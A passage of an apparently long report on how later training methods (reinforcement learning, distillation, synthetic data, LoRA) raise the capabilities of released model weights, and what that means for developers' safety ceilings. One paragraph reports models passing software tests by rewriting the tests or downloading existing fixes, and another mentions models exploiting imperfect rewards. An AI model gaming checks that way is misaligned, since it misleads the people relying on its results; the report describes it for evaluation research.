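Tülu 3 beat Meta's versions on average at all three sizes: 65.1 to 62.9 with 8 billion parameters, 76.2 to 74.1 with 70 billion, and 80.7 to 79.0 with 405 billion. But these averages include a safety score and a test of how often a judge prefers the model's replies, and neither is a good measure of what a model can do. Without those two, Tülu 3's lead shrinks to about half a point at 8 and 405 billion parameters, and Meta leads by 0.3 points at 70 billion. Meta's versions also scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, at every size. So in 2024, a good open training recipe roughly matched the developer's own on capability.

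The stages contributed unevenly. On MATH, the largest model scored 63.4 after supervised fine-tuning, 59.9 after DPO and 67.3 after reinforcement learning, the newest of the three methods. It beat Meta's version, which scored 66.6, only after the reinforcement learning stage.

GLM-4.5-Air provides a more striking case. Z.ai, a Chinese company, released this model in July 2025, again with both base weights and a tuned version. Two outside teams have since trained the same base weights. In late 2025, the start-up Prime Intellect used supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning on up to 512 Nvidia H200 chips. Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-3*, report that the result scored 69.3% on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of programming problems, 8 points above Z.ai's version. In September 2026, a team at Amazon published an eight-stage recipe. Chang, Cheng and colleagues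 (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, tested all three versions with the same software:

| Test | Z.ai's version | INTELLECT-3 | Rufus-Air |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming problems) | 59.6 | 70.1 | 76.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 50.6 | 46.0 | 65.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (tasks on a command line) | 24.7 | 25.8 | 42.7 |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 22.7 | 12.3 | 37.1 |
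| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 33.6 | 29.3 | 76.9 |
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 86.5 | 82.6 | 86.7 |
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 73.9 | 72.4 | 75.6 |
| Arena-Hard v2 (creative writing) | 60.3 | 45.4 | 53.0 |

Rufus-Air beat the developer's version on 19 of the 20 tests, all except creative writing. INTELLECT-3 beat it on only 8. An evaluator who looked at this model at the end of 2025 could have concluded that outsiders could improve little on Z.ai's version except in programming. Less than a year later, that conclusion would have been badly wrong. Amazon ran the tests and built one of the models, so the results call for some caution. Scores also depend on test conditions. INTELLECT-3 scored 88.0% on AIME 2025 when its makers tested it and 83.8% when Amazon did, a difference larger than several of the gaps in the table.

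Some of the gain came from training data rather than new algorithms. The Amazon team began with supervised fine-tuning on nine million examples from 17 public data sets, many of them containing answers from other strong models. After this stage alone, the model beat Z.ai's finished version on four of the five tests reported, trailing only on GPQA. Reinforcement learning then closed the gap on GPQA, and one stage of it added 14 points on IFBench. Even in reinforcement learning, Chang and colleagues found that progress in reasoning depended more on choosing suitable problems than on the details of the algorithm. They dropped problems that the model nearly always solved or never solved, which should help, given how GRPO computes its advantages.

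The gains were small on science questions and large on long tasks with tools. Wallace and colleagues attributed gpt-oss's failed hacking attempts mostly to poor handling of long tasks, so a recipe that adds 18 points on a command-line test would plausibly help. It would probably help gpt-oss less than it helped GLM-4.5-Air, because gpt-oss had already had extensive reinforcement learning and outsiders can start only from its finished weights.

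Developers stay ahead in some comparisons. In *TrainExplorer* (2026), AI coding agents post-trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model that Alibaba released in April 2025. Alibaba's own tuned version averaged 44.8 across seven tests, and the untuned base model averaged 4.5. The version trained by OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 36.5, and the one trained by Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, averaged 30.8. Yet the Codex version beat Alibaba's on calling software functions, 93.5 to 84.0. A developer can therefore be well ahead on average and still be behind on the one skill an attacker needs.

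### Does training create abilities or make them reliable?

Amazon's results hint that training with checkable rewards mostly improves reliability. One stage raised the share of LiveCodeBench problems solved on the first attempt by 7.3 points, from 68.6% to 75.9%, but raised the share solved at least once in eight attempts by only 2.3 points, from 85.1% to 87.4%. Much of the gain therefore came from problems the model could already sometimes solve.

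In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) systematically compared models before and after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. They measured pass@$k$ (problems solved within $k$ attempts) in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models scored higher at $k=1$, but the original models caught up and overtook them as $k$ grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics test, a model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher at $k=128$ before this training than after it.

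Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 2% of its attempts. Training raises the rate to 60% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, so the average first-attempt score rises from 2% to 30%. With 256 attempts, however, the untrained model would almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model could solve only one.

Yue and colleagues checked by hand whether the untrained model had solved the hardest AIME 2024 problems within its reach by reasoning or just by guessing the right number after many attempts. Leaving out one ambiguous case, they found at least one sound chain of reasoning for five problems out of six. Guessing is also implausible in programming, where code must pass every test, and the pattern there was the same. Their further claim, that the trained model's reasoning already lay within the untrained model's range, has weaker support because it rests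 partly on a probability analysis of just two problems.

The models were also fairly small, and the training runs were modest by the standards of a large developer. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much longer training would change the result. They also found an exception, in which a model trained on a stronger model's reasoning solved more problems than its base model at every $k$.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports a way past the limit. The method uses repeated sampling to find problems at or beyond the edge of what the model can solve, gives the model a teacher's guidance on those problems, and then applies reinforcement learning to consolidate what it has learned. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 on Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. The result doesn't contradict the finding about reinforcement learning alone, because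 the model had a teacher's help. But outsiders can use teachers too, so the finding is less useful as a limit on what they can achieve.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, try to clarify what the two sides disagree about. They define a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can practically produce within a finite budget. Training that makes those behaviours more likely is elicitation, and training that enlarges the set is creation. Evaluators usually use the word elicitation more broadly. On this account, the type of algorithm doesn't determine whether training elicits or creates a capability. Imitation can create one if the examples come from a better source, and reinforcement learning may only amplify behaviours the model could already produce.

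Their argument uses the same formula for the best model as the DPO derivation. Comparing two answers $a$ and $b$ under that formula gives

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)} + \frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}.$$

Suppose a correct answer is a thousand times rarer than a common wrong one, and its reward is higher by 1. The first term is then about $-6.9$. With $\beta = 0.2$, the second term is 5, and the wrong answer is still about seven times as likely as the correct one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the second term is 10, and the correct answer becomes about 22 times as likely as the wrong one. A small change in the training set-up can therefore make it look as if a new ability has suddenly appeared, even though the model could already produce the answer.

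Li and Liu distinguish answers a model gives only rarely from behaviours behind a barrier, where success requires a long series of unlikely steps. Rewarding final answers does little for these behaviours, because the model almost never reaches a correct one. The trainer has to change how the model produces its attempts, for example by searching over partial solutions, rewarding useful intermediate steps or adding tools. Li and Liu accept that reinforcement learning can help to create capabilities when combined with such changes.

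Their paper is a conceptual argument without experiments, and they concede that accessible support has no single agreed measure. It depends partly on the budget, which makes a fixed boundary hard to draw, since a behaviour that appears once in 100,000 attempts is within reach of some budgets but not others.

### What each answer implies for a lasting ceiling

If training only makes existing abilities reliable, an evaluator can estimate a ceiling without guessing what researchers will invent. The evaluator runs the model hundreds of times on each task and counts the tasks it solves at least once. Later methods might raise the first-attempt score to that level but not above it.

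Such a ceiling would last, but it could be very high. Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms and found that, with each one, the trained model's first-attempt score was more than 40 points below the untrained model's score with 256 attempts. OpenAI expected gpt-oss to solve 75% of professional hacking challenges in 367 attempts. On the elicitation view, that figure is a rough guide to what a better training method might one day achieve in a single attempt. An evaluator should also run this test both before and after reinforcement learning, because training can make some solutions disappear.

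The method breaks down on long tasks. If a model gets each step of a 20-step attack right half the time, it completes the whole attack about once in a million attempts, so a test with several hundred attempts will almost certainly record no successes. If the trainer can reward each step separately and raise its success rate to 95%, the model completes the attack 36% of the time. So although every model scored zero without hints on OpenAI's emulated networks, those scores are poor evidence of a lasting limit. The method is also hard to use in biology, where an expert would have to grade hundreds of answers to every open-ended question.

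If training can create new abilities, testing today's model can't set a limit on what it could do after later training, no matter how many attempts it gets. The developer then has to rely on the gap between the measured score and the threshold, and on an estimate of how fast outsiders are closing it.

The evidence so far favours the elicitation view for reinforcement learning alone, at least in runs of the size that Yue and colleagues studied. But anyone who downloads a model can also add a teacher, tools, search or new data, and both sides of the dispute accept that such additions can extend what a model can do. A score from many attempts is best read as an early warning of what later training could make routine, and neither side would support a developer's claim that it is a permanent ceiling.

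## Better training data and cheaper adaptation

Fine-tuning needs examples or tasks to train on, and these are often scarce, as they were in OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss. Developers and outsiders can now use models to write much of the training material and can adapt a large model on far less hardware than full fine-tuning needs. Better data can raise $S(t)$, the best attainable score, while lower hardware requirements mainly let more people reach scores that well-funded groups could already reach.

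### A synthetic data pipeline, step by step

Synthetic data is training material that a model writes. Haluptzok, Bowers and Kalai (2022), in *Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better*, built an early pipeline for it using programming puzzles. Each puzzle is a short Python function that returns "true" only for a correct input. One of them asks for a number $c$ such that $c + 50{,}000 = 174{,}653$, and the solution is code that does the subtraction. The pipeline starts from 155 existing puzzles and has five steps:

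1. Generate tasks. The model reads a random sample of puzzles and continues the list with new ones. The researchers discarded duplicates, broken code and puzzles with trivial answers, about half of the total.
2. Generate answers. The model attempts each remaining puzzle 128 times.
3. Check the answers and discard failures. A Python interpreter runs every attempt, and the pipeline keeps up to eight correct solutions per puzzle.
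4. Train. The researchers fine-tune the model on the surviving pairs of puzzles and solutions.
5. Repeat with the improved model.

The first round produced 25,000 pairs and the second a million. The researchers stopped there because the second round had improved the score only modestly and a third would have been expensive.

They tested GPT-Neo 2.7B, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters, on 228 other puzzles. It solved 7.5% of them within 100 attempts before fine-tuning, and 20.6% after fine-tuning on a million pairs it had generated itself. Fine-tuning on 635 solutions to the existing puzzles raised the score only to 10.5%, probably because there were so few. A shortage of training tasks like OpenAI's may therefore be temporary, at least in fields where a program can check the answers.

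*CLI-Universe* (2026) applies the same idea to command-line work. The pipeline first combines a subject, a type of skill and a kind of work into a rough task idea. An AI agent then searches real software projects and their documentation so the task involves real tools and known faults. Next, the pipeline builds a self-contained virtual computer with the necessary files and services. One agent writes tests for the task while another solves it using a hidden hint, and neither sees the other's work.

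The pipeline then keeps a task only if an agent fails without the hint and succeeds with it, which removes tasks that are too easy to teach anything. The tests must also fail on the untouched computer and pass once the solution has run. Only 33.6% of candidate tasks survive the whole process.

The researchers used 6,000 recorded solutions by Kimi-K2.6, a 2026 model, to fine-tune three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models from April 2025. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks, the models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters scored 2.5%, 4.0% and 3.4% before this training and 10.9%, 23.0% and 33.4% after it. Their initial scores were similarly low, but they improved by very different amounts, which is a good reason not to judge how much a model could improve from the released version alone.

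### What the checker adds, and where there is none

Without a check, a model trains on its own mistakes. Haluptzok and colleagues measured the effect of checking with a million pairs from Codex, a stronger OpenAI model. GPT-Neo 2.7B reached 21.5% after training on unchecked pairs and 38.2% after training on checked ones. Unchecked data from the stronger model was barely better than GPT-Neo's own checked data. Even checked puzzles from a model about twenty times smaller than GPT-Neo 2.7B raised its score to 15.4%. A weak model can help teach a stronger one because the interpreter adds information that neither model has.

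Removing failed attempts from the training data also helped in the more recent pipeline. Qwen3-32B scored 33.4% after training on only the 6,000 successful solutions, but 28.2% after training on all 10,000 attempts.

*Tmax* (2026) generated 13,565 command-line tasks and deliberately skipped the expensive step of having a strong model confirm that each one was sound, leaving the filtering to the later reinforcement learning stage. That stage still needs a test for each task, so *Tmax* only postponed the check and is not a real counterexample.

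Models can also fool checkers. *No Second Run* (2026) describes a pipeline that turned 260,000 proposed changes to software projects into 220,000 tasks, collected about two million attempts at them and kept 1.1 million. Some models passed the tests without solving the task, for example by downloading the project's own fix, installing an already repaired version or rewriting the tests. A model trained on such tricks would learn to cheat, so the developers used AI agents to search the recorded attempts for them.

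Haluptzok and colleagues note that most subjects outside programming lack a checker that gives a definite answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives writing as an example. For such tasks, DeepSeek used human-written examples and kept reinforcement learning short, because a model can learn to exploit an imperfect reward.

Answers in biology are mostly slow and expensive to check, because the final check on a laboratory procedure is an experiment. For some skills, trainers can avoid this by setting problems whose answers they already know, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss by planting errors in protocols. But planted errors can only teach a model to find mistakes, not to devise a new procedure that works.

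Synthetic data that has been checked for correctness can raise the best attainable result where a lack of good examples was the limit. For now, it should raise the upper bound on capabilities faster in hacking than in biology, where answers are harder to check reliably without an expert. A model that could grade biology answers as reliably as an expert would narrow the difference.

### Learning from a stronger model

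In distillation, a trainer fine-tunes one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and the trainer doesn't need access to the teacher's weights. Distillation makes an upper-bound claim about the student become less reliable over time, because stronger teachers keep appearing while the student's original weights stay the same. A developer who tests a model using the best teacher available still doesn't know how much next year's teacher will add.

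In January 2025, DeepSeek fine-tuned six models that other companies had already released, using about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning generated by its new model R1. R1 had scored 79.8% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Two of the six models were Meta's Llama models, and four belonged to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, which *Not All Correct Answers Are Equal* (2025) dates to September 2024. DeepSeek used no reinforcement learning on the six models.

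*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested two of the Qwen models before and after:

| Model and test | Base weights | Alibaba's tuned version | DeepSeek's distilled version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, AIME 2024 | 11.3 | 12.0 | 28.7 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, AIME 2025 | 5.7 | 11.7 | 22.3 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, MATH-500 | 51.7 | 74.7 | 84.9 |
| 7 billion parameters, AIME 2024 | 20.7 | 15.7 | 52.3 |
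| 7 billion parameters, AIME 2025 | 8.7 | 10.7 | 39.0 |
| 7 billion parameters, MATH-500 | 64.3 | 82.9 | 94.1 |

AIME has only 30 problems, so scores vary by several points between runs, but the gains are much larger than that. The 2025 examination took place after DeepSeek published the models, so they cannot have memorised its answers. If Alibaba had presented its own 7-billion-parameter version as the most that anyone could get from those weights, the claim would have been wrong by more than 36 points on AIME 2024 within four months. The error would have been largely drift, because the teacher model did not exist when Alibaba released the weights.

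DeepSeek tried to improve the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model without a teacher by applying large-scale reinforcement learning directly to its base weights. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of follow-up work, lists that version at 47.0% on AIME 2024 and the distilled one at 72.6%. Using a teacher therefore raised the best known result for these weights, rather than only reaching an existing result with less compute.

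Outsiders soon improved the distilled versions with reinforcement learning. By May 2025, the best scores in the survey for these further-trained versions were 79.7% with 32 billion parameters (up from 72.6%), 69.8% with 7 billion (up from 55.5%) and 43.1% with 1.5 billion (up from 28.9%). These are mostly the developers' own figures, and the smallest differences may be noise, but the 7-billion-parameter model's score had risen from about 20% to about 70% in eight months. The smallest model's scores suggest that size still limits what a student can learn.

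How much this matters for safety depends partly on the teacher. DeepSeek published R1's weights, so anyone who wanted the strongest mathematical reasoning could use R1. A student that catches up with an open teacher can disprove an absolute claim about the student while adding little to what people can already do. A student adds more if its teacher is a hosted model whose provider monitors its use, or if the student runs on hardware that the teacher is too large for. R1's underlying model has 671 billion parameters, about twenty times as many as the largest Qwen student.

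### Later recipes on one set of weights

Fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-32B show how quickly training data can improve. Several teams fine-tuned the model for command-line work in 2026, and *Terminal-Universe* (2026) collected most of their scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0. One of the scores comes from *Meta-Task* (2026), which uses AI agents to write the training tasks.

| Training data | Examples | Score (%) |
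|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.4 |
| Terminal-Lego | 15,300 | 24.3 |
| Nemotron-Terminal | 490,000 | 27.4 |
| Terminal-World | 5,700 | 31.5 |
| *Meta-Task* | 3,200 | 31.8 |
| *CLI-Universe* | 6,000 | 33.4 |

The largest data set produced one of the lower scores. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a collection of the same size, made by the same method. Nearly half of it is adapted mathematics, programming and software-repair problems, and DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the solutions. Meta-Task used a newer teacher, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, and scored 4.4 points higher with less than a hundredth of the examples.

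These results don't show how much of the gain came from the teacher and how much from the tasks. CLI-Universe varied only the teacher, and Qwen3-32B scored 31.2% when trained on solutions from DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 33.4% on solutions from Kimi-K2.6. But both teachers date from 2026, so the comparison doesn't measure how much a generation of progress in teachers raises scores.

Gains on the newer Qwen3.5-27B have been smaller, probably because Alibaba had already trained it more heavily for this kind of work. Before any outside training, it scored about 41% on the same test. Terminal-Universe raised this to 52.8% with 32,000 examples. *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (2026) raised it from the same baseline to 47.9%, using three rounds of task generation and training on successful attempts by Qwen3.5. The smaller gains fit OpenAI's expectation that heavily trained models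 have less room to improve, though Terminal-Universe's 11-point gain would still exceed the 9-point margin in the earlier worked example.

All of these tests cover ordinary computer work, so they are only indirect evidence about hacking.

### Low-rank adaptation

Full fine-tuning changes every weight, and the memory it needs is often the main obstacle for small teams. A common set-up uses about 16 bytes for each weight it trains, to store the weight, the direction of its next change and running averages of past changes. A model with 70 billion weights therefore needs about 1,120 gigabytes, while a large data-centre chip typically has between 80 and 200 gigabytes of memory.

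Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them. Most of a model's weights sit in large matrices. For each matrix $W$ that the trainer wants to adapt, LoRA uses

$$W' = W + \alpha BA.$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The trainer chooses a small number for $r$, the rank, and a multiplier $\alpha$ for the size of the correction. Training changes only $A$ and $B$, so it adjusts $r(d+k)$ numbers where full fine-tuning would adjust $dk$. For an 8192 by 8192 matrix at rank 16,

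$$16 \times (8192 + 8192) = 262{,}144 \quad\text{replaces}\quad 8192 \times 8192 = 67{,}108{,}864,$$

or about 0.4%. The saving has a price, because $BA$ can change the matrix in at most 16 independent directions.

If the same proportion held across the whole 70-billion-parameter model, the trained part would need about 4.5 gigabytes. The frozen weights would take up another 140 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each. Quantised adaptation, often called QLoRA, stores the frozen weights at lower precision. At 4 bits each, they need 35 gigabytes, so the model fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip with some room for the calculations. The rounding loses a little accuracy, but training the correction can recover some of it.

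#### When it matches full fine-tuning

Whether LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning depends heavily on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared the two methods on recognising unsafe prompts, with 15 runs each. At learning rates chosen in advance, full fine-tuning averaged 84.6% and LoRA 82.6%. Both worked best at a quarter of the chosen rate, and using the chosen rate instead lowered LoRA's score by 3.4 points but full fine-tuning's by only 0.2. A better rate for each method might therefore have removed the whole gap. An evaluator who uses LoRA without tuning the learning rate can mistake the effect of a bad rate for a limit on the model's capabilities.

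*Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) explains why LoRA's settings are hard to tune. The rank, the multiplier, the starting values of $A$ and $B$, and the learning rate jointly determine the size of the correction, so changing one can spoil a good choice of another. The paper also identifies a configuration in which the best learning rate is the same for LoRA and full fine-tuning, so a team could find that rate with LoRA, using less compute, before starting a full run.

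Newer versions of LoRA seem to add little. In *Learning Rate Matters* (2026), plain LoRA and its variants scored within about two points of each other on mathematics and programming when used to fine-tune Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model. No variant was consistently best across ranks.

Evidence from another field supports the same conclusion. *LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers* (2026) adapted a model that analyses acoustic images by training 0.26% of its weights. The researchers could not distinguish the results from those of full fine-tuning, but the uncertainty was more than three times the measured difference, so full fine-tuning could still be modestly better. Meta-Task is better evidence for language models. It used LoRA and came within two points of the best score in the table above.

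LoRA is more likely to fall short when a model has to absorb a lot of new knowledge, because a small correction can store only a limited amount. Success with LoRA on command-line work does not show that it could match full fine-tuning on a large collection of specialist biology texts.

LoRA and quantisation mostly let more people reach an existing result. OpenAI assumed a seven-figure budget, which already covers full fine-tuning, so cheaper adaptation barely changes its upper bound. A claim about what a hobbyist with one rented chip could do is much more likely to become outdated, because methods that used to be out of reach now fit the budget. Cheaper adaptation also affects every claim indirectly, because when more people can afford to experiment, someone is likely to find a better recipe sooner.

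### Tuning with few examples

If a small set of good examples were enough, outsiders could use less data as well as less hardware. The best-known test of this idea uses s1K, a set of 1,000 selected questions with long worked solutions. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) compared Qwen2.5 models trained on s1K with DeepSeek's distilled versions, which were trained on about 800 times as many examples.

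With 32 billion parameters, the s1K model almost kept up on two of the three tests. It scored 60.1% on GPQA's science questions, against 59.6% for DeepSeek's version, and 87.0% against 91.4% on MATH. On AIME it managed only 36.7%, against 83.3%. With 7 billion parameters it was far behind on all three tests, and its 16.7% on GPQA was below the 25% expected from guessing, perhaps because it often failed to give a valid answer. (The comparison is not perfectly fair. DeepSeek started from different versions of the Qwen weights, including one specialised in mathematics at the smaller size.)

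Small data sets have also had mixed results on command-line tasks. The 3,200 examples from Meta-Task added 28 points to Qwen3-32B's score. *FACET* (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B on 1,200 long, carefully checked examples. On a later version of Terminal-Bench, Terminal-Universe lists the resulting model at 47.6%, compared with 46.2% before this training and 58.1% for Terminal-Universe's own version, which was trained on 32,000 examples. A likely explanation is that a few examples help a lot when a model has the necessary ability but has not learned to apply it to the task, and much less when its developer has already taught it to do so.

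Tuning with few examples lets more people reach part of what a model can do, but there is little evidence that it raises the maximum. Small data sets can also mislead evaluators. An evaluator who fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter model on s1K alone would have underestimated the attainable AIME score by more than 46 points, even though the results on science questions would have seemed to show the model's full ability.

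### What a tenfold gain in data efficiency is worth

For most models, *No Second Run* reports, test scores rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the amount of fine-tuning data. If $N$ is the amount of data and $N_0$ the amount at the first measurement, the score is

$$s(N) = b + k \log_{10}\frac{N}{N_0}.$$

Here $b$ is the score at the first measurement and $k$ is the number of points gained each time the data grow tenfold. The authors compared their own model, 801-30B-A3B, with Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B:

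| Test | Points per tenfold, 801-30B-A3B | Points per tenfold, Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL (calling software functions) | 8.6 | 3.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro (fixing real software) | 9.2 | 5.0 |

If a new method makes each example $g$ times as useful, training on the same number of examples has the same effect as training on $g$ times as many, and the score rises by $k \log_{10} g$. A tenfold gain in data efficiency adds $k$ points, or between 3.3 and 9.2 in these measurements. A doubling adds about $0.3k$, or roughly 1 to 3 points.

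The developer in the earlier example has a margin of 9 points. A tenfold gain in data efficiency is just enough to use up that margin if $k$ is 9.2, but it would take a gain of more than 500-fold if $k$ is 3.3. The same advance can therefore invalidate one claim and barely affect another. A developer can estimate $k$ for its own model by testing at several points during a fine-tuning run, as these researchers did.

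Other results suggest that $k$ can lie well outside this range. DeepSeek's data set has 800,000 examples, 800 times as many as the 1,000 in s1K, or about 2.9 tenfold increases. For models with 32 billion parameters, the difference in scores is about 1.5 points per tenfold increase on MATH, where scores were already high, and about 16 on AIME. These comparisons are rough because the two data sets also differ in quality.

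The straight line does not hold at very low or very high scores. Qwen3-30B-A3B scored zero on SWE-bench Pro at its first three measurements, up to step 120, and had reached 8.8% by step 1,922, so an evaluator who stopped early would have seen no sign of the later progress. No score can rise above 100%, and scores on many tests flatten well before that. The published slopes also cover only two models on two tests.

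The formula also assumes that the extra examples are as good as the first ones. In the Qwen3-32B results, 3,200 examples beat 490,000, so the number of examples is a poor guide to performance when their quality differs. Better data can raise the starting score $b$, the slope $k$ or both.

Better data efficiency raises the best attainable score as long as the score is still rising with more data. Once the score levels off, better efficiency only saves money, and mainly lets people with less data match the results of those with more.

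## Measuring how far new methods raise results on unchanged weights

Most of the gains described so far were reported by teams introducing a new method. They show that old weights can improve a great deal, but not how often this happens. A developer who has to allow for later gains needs to know how much a typical new method adds and how quickly the best results rise across many models. Researchers first tried to estimate this by converting improvements into equivalent amounts of training compute. Later studies have tracked scores directly.

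### Compute-equivalent gain

Ten extra points on a mathematics test and ten on a test of web browsing are hard to compare. Davidson and colleagues therefore express each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a model's initial training compute would have to grow to bring the same improvement. The calculation has four steps:

1. Train a model with an amount of compute $C$ and measure its score, $p$, without the enhancement.
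2. Measure the score, $p^*$, of a model trained with the same compute and given the enhancement.
3. Estimate the compute, $C'$, that a model without the enhancement would need to score $p^*$.
4. Divide $C'$ by $C$.

Ideally, all the models would make the best possible use of their training compute.

One of the survey's cases concerns a verifier, a model that picks the best of many attempted solutions to a mathematics problem. Researchers had trained verifiers by checking only the final answers of example solutions. They then had people check every reasoning step, and the score rose by about 8 points. Under the older method, a model with roughly 200 times as much training compute had scored 72%, against 52% for the smaller one, so 200 times the compute was worth 20 points. If scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, the 8 points correspond to

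$$\frac{C'}{C} = 200^{8/20} \approx 8.$$

Each point takes about 1.3 times as much compute, so eight points take about 8 times as much (1.3^8). The fine-tuning used about 0.001% as much compute as the original training. The main expense was the labour of labelling 800,000 steps, which would take people over 1,000 hours even at five seconds a step.

On a graph of score against training compute, the compute-equivalent gain is a horizontal distance and the drift $D(t)$ in an upper-bound claim is a vertical one, so converting between them requires the slope of the curve. If ten times the compute adds 20 points, a 4-point improvement has a compute-equivalent gain of $10^{4/20} \approx 1.6$. If it adds only 2 points, the same improvement has a gain of 100. A very large gain can therefore mean that the enhancement is powerful, or just that extra training compute barely raises scores on that test.

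### The 2023 survey and the missing trend

Davidson and colleagues applied this method to more than a dozen enhancements from the research literature. Most had a compute-equivalent gain above 5, and many had a gain above 20. The gain often varied widely between tests.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time compute, as a share of initial training |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates; none in translation | About 0.1% |
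| Fine-tuning on self-written programming puzzles | Over 22 | About 0.04% |
| Fine-tuning on a stronger model's explanations | About 10 | About 2.5% |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on science tests; over 67 on mathematics | About 10% |
| Choosing among 100 solutions with a verifier | Over 26 | About 0.05% |
| Fine-tuning on human demonstrations and preferences | Over 3,900 at following instructions; none on many language tests | About 0.31% |

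These figures are now mainly of historical interest, since they describe models of the GPT-3 and GPT-4 generations. Davidson and colleagues also acknowledge faults in them. They ran no experiments of their own and relied on the papers that introduced the enhancements, whose authors had reason to pick tests on which their methods did well. Two of the estimates compare models from different families, so differences in design and training data may partly explain the results. The figures for step-by-step prompting used a large Google model that was trained on too little data for its size. That made extra compute look less useful than it was and inflated the gain, and estimates from newer models were smaller. For cleaned mathematical text combined with voting among several answers, the straight-line formula gave a gain of 1.2 million on one test. Davidson and colleagues attribute such implausible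 values to the formula, and they trust the overall picture more than any single estimate.

Davidson and colleagues suspected that combining enhancements brings diminishing returns, so two methods that each give a tenfold gain may give much less than a hundredfold gain together. Too few studies reported both individual and combined results to measure this effect.

Even perfect estimates of this kind would give the size of each improvement, not how fast improvements arrive. Davidson and colleagues suggested tracking how the best available gain rises over time, partly so that developers could set safety buffers. Published figures are too sparse for this, and rates extrapolated from them are very rough. A usable forecast would need new experiments, especially on how well enhancements combine and on tests relevant to dangerous capabilities.

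Developers' policies also lack this data. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 25% for its treatment of post-training enhancements. The developer said it accounted for uncertainty about them but did not state how large an allowance it made. The review suggested using forecasting exercises to justify the rate of progress the developer assumes.

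### Capability boundaries

A much larger study avoids the conversion into compute and looks at scores directly. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, combined results for about 5,000 existing models with about 2,000 that they evaluated themselves (2,400 by another count in the paper). Most of the existing results came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models that closed in March 2025. The study covers six tests:

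- IFEval, on following precise instructions
- BBH, a varied set of difficult reasoning problems
- MATH Lvl 5, the hardest problems in a collection of competition mathematics
- GPQA, on difficult science questions
- MUSR, on multi-step reasoning about long stories
- MMLU-Pro, on academic and professional knowledge

For each test, they estimated a capability boundary, a high quantile of the scores reached by models built with a given amount of initial training compute. They used the 0.98 quantile, the level that 98% of such models don't exceed. With $z$ as the base-ten logarithm of the compute, the boundary has the form

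$$q(z) = y_0 + L\,\sigma(a + \beta z), \qquad \beta \ge 0,$$

where $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in preference training. The curve rises from a floor of $y_0$ towards a ceiling of $y_0 + L$. At $10^{24}$ operations, about what it takes to train an 8-billion-parameter model on 21 trillion words or pieces of words, the estimated boundary is 83% on IFEval, 56% on MMLU-Pro, 54% on MATH Lvl 5 and 42% on GPQA.

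To make the curve follow the top of the data, the fitting procedure penalises errors unequally. A model that scores 10 points above the curve adds 9.8 to the total penalty, and one that scores 10 points below adds only 0.2. The total is smallest when about 2% of the models lie above the curve. (The researchers used a slightly smoothed version of this penalty.)

Zhang and colleagues chose not to fit the single best score at each level of compute. That score can rise just because more people submit models, since each model is another chance at a lucky result. A single outlier can also distort it. One fine-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B, called "Benchmaxx", scored 83% on BBH and 48% on MATH Lvl 5, while the next-best models built on the same weights scored 36% and 8%. The researchers did not investigate why, but such isolated results can come from training on the test questions.

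Leaving out outliers makes sense when planning a training budget, but it is riskier when making an upper-bound claim. The attainable score $S(t)$ is a maximum, so one adversary with a better method can raise it, even if the capability boundary stays the same.

### Testing a boundary on later models

To see how stable the boundaries were, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard into four periods. The first ran to June 2024, and the other three were the quarters from July 2024 to March 2025. They fitted a boundary to each period and tested it on the next one.

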